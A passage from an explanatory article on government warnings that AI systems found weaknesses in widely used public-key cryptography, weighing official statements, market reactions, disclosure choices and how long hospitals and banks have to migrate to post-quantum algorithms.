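Britain followed on 3 December. The NCSC asked organisations with valuable data, critical systems or complex technology to finish their highest-priority work by 1 January 2031, its existing deadline, and recommended "a measured approach" for most others. According to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in use but would not describe it.

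### What had the companies found?

Officials had confirmed that the discovery existed and that it affected some cryptography in use. The best-placed person to hint at more was Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing. When asked on X what was vulnerable, he advised people to assume "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", according to The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’: Tech giants urge encryption overhaul after AI warning*. This may have been a cautious rule of thumb, since a quantum computer would break both anyway.

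The NSA's guidance is some evidence against a general break of RSA. It allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change, which would be strange advice if the agency thought attackers could soon break keys of that size. The NSA also tells operators to remove several methods that are common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. These methods were already unapproved for national security systems, so the instruction doesn't show that anyone has found a flaw in them.

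Anthropic's lattice papers probably concern a different finding from the one behind the warning. The NSA referred to several companies, and telling everyone to install ML-KEM would make little sense as a response to a weakness in ML-KEM. Some cryptographers therefore concluded that at least one discovery was still secret. The official wording does not settle the question, because ML-KEM is already in use and Matishak and Martin could not establish whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers.

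The rest was guesswork. The newsletter SemiAnalysis predicted from the laboratories' progress that the world would have to redo its cryptography within "weeks or months, not years". AI had become useful to codebreakers. In July, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Anthropic disclosed an attack it had found with Claude Mythos Preview on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. In September, an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, but this took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, and produced no faster method.

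### "Significant", but not "immediate and widespread"

The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat", while the joint statement said that they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, because the joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. The discoveries could still include a flaw that lets someone attack one rare system today, or a flaw in every bank's encryption that nobody can exploit for five years, and a bank would prepare very differently for each.

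According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA was referring to both the AI discoveries and potential advances in quantum computing. The Reuters story in The Straits Times applied the phrase to the discoveries alone, which makes the danger sound closer.

Investors seem to have given more weight to the first wording. By 3 December, bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, had fallen 14% in a day, from over $59,000 to about $51,000, before recovering to more than $54,000. Shares in the trading platform Coinbase fell 9.8%, while Cloudflare's rose 12.5%, according to CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why*. One investment adviser thought bitcoin was in no immediate danger and that investors were pricing in the cost of upgrading it. The fall is therefore poor evidence that anyone had learned what the flaw was.

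Many cryptographers had found the earlier rumours exaggerated. In CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped*, Jameson Lopp, the security chief of the bitcoin company Casa, pointed out that a method can be fast in the mathematical sense and still be too slow to run. Bart Preneel of KU Leuven called Anthropic's lattice finding "a big theoretical result" but thought it would take many more surprises to make it dangerous.

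Others suspected the companies' motives. Anthropic's share price rose 15% while the rumours spread, so its silence was profitable, but that does not show that it stayed silent for the money. The eight companies risked little by signing their statement, and several sell services that customers would buy when they migrate. Whitehouse's confirmation is stronger evidence, because he had no product to sell and was telling people not to worry about their bank accounts. But people outside the briefings could not check the finding itself, although they could check the lattice papers.

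### Who was told what

The AI companies told the US government, which assessed the findings with the technology companies involved. The agencies did not say when the first disclosure happened, so outsiders cannot tell how long the warning took to reach them. Cloudflare learned enough for Prince to call the matter urgent. If the other signatories knew as much, they could begin with the systems most at risk.

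A hospital probably heard about the warning within a day, because the story was in the news everywhere, but it learned only that it should hurry. The NSA had written its advisory for national security systems. The joint statement lists healthcare among the critical sectors and promises companies in those sectors more information. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the statement contains no timelines or technical requirements.

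The hospital could still act on the NSA's checklist, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reproduces. It should list where it uses public-key cryptography, require post-quantum algorithms in new equipment, and make sure it can change algorithms again later. The purchasing rule is probably the most urgent, because a scanner bought in January 2027 and kept for ten years would still be in use in 2037, two years after the last deadline. The NSA advises isolating and monitoring old equipment that the hospital cannot fix immediately.

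Suppliers can do much of the rest. According to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*, Whitehouse said 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and Cloudflare reported the same for 73% of the human traffic reaching its network. Many people got this protection through an ordinary browser or website update, but it does not extend to the signature check inside an old scanner.

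### Was there enough time?

The margin, lead time minus preparation time, depends on a date that nobody has published. Suppose a British bank finishes its highest-priority work on 1 January 2031. If attackers have to wait for a quantum computer and the experts GAO cited are right, the bank's margin is about 4 to 14 years.

But a flaw that works on ordinary computers could bring the date much closer. If an open-weight model could rediscover the method four to seven months after the warning, the bank's margin would be about −3.5 to −3.75 years. That estimate assumes the lag for cyber skills also applies to mathematical discoveries, which may take more computing power than a criminal can afford. A criminal might instead steal the method from the developer. Its description could be a few pages long, so limits on how fast data can leave the developer's computers would do little to stop the theft.

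The official deadlines also allow more time than an emergency migration would take, because the NCSC lets organisations migrate as they replace equipment on their normal schedule. Whitehouse, who knew about the discovery, judged the British timetable "sufficient in order to manage the risk effectively". That is some evidence that officials did not expect a widespread break before 2031, although an official who feared a panic might have said something similar.

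For data that must stay secret, the hospital also has to subtract the time it will remain sensitive from the margin. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), a joint warning with CISA and NIST, cautioned that spies could target sensitive data now and break its encryption later. If the hospital switches on 1 January 2031 and attackers can break the old cryptography from 1 January 2036, a record intercepted the day before the switch could be read about five years later.

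| What the old cryptography protects | How long it must stay secret | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a scanner's software update | Not secret | 5 years |
| Negotiations over a one-year contract | 1 year | 4 years |
| A patient's genetic test | 30 years | −25 years |

To protect the genetic test fully, the hospital would have had to switch by 2006, long before NIST published the new standards. Switching cannot protect records that someone has already copied, but each month of delay exposes more. The hospital should therefore switch the connections that carry genetic and psychiatric records before those that carry staff rotas.

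### Could officials have said more?

A software maker can distribute a fix soon after it learns of a flaw, so researchers usually publish the details after some months. Fixing a flaw in a widely used cryptographic algorithm may take until 2035. Publishing the method early could expose everyone who has not finished the fix, but keeping it secret for that long is probably unrealistic. The rumours in November spread even though few people knew the facts behind them.

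Officials could have named the algorithm without publishing the method. Suppose a hospital has 200 systems to convert, 20 of which use the weak algorithm, and its technicians can convert five a week. If they know which algorithm is weak, they can convert those 20 first and finish them in four weeks, rather than the 40 they might otherwise need. In this example, naming the algorithm helps the hospital unless it lets attackers strike more than 36 weeks sooner.

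Disclosing the name might well help others find the weakness. It would tell every intelligence agency where to point its own AI models, and knowing that a weakness exists is a large part of finding it. This makes the secrecy easier to justify than the late, vague notices about Mythos Preview's hacking skills.

Officials could, however, have revealed less sensitive facts. It would have helped a hospital to know whether the discovery threatens key agreement, signatures or both. If it threatens only signatures, data that spies have already copied is no more exposed than before, and the hospital can start with its devices. If it threatens key agreement, the patient records come first. Officials could also have set a date for their next update. Prince wrote that he could not give all the details "yet", and a hospital deciding whether to replace a scanner this year or next would want to know how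 long it had to wait for them.
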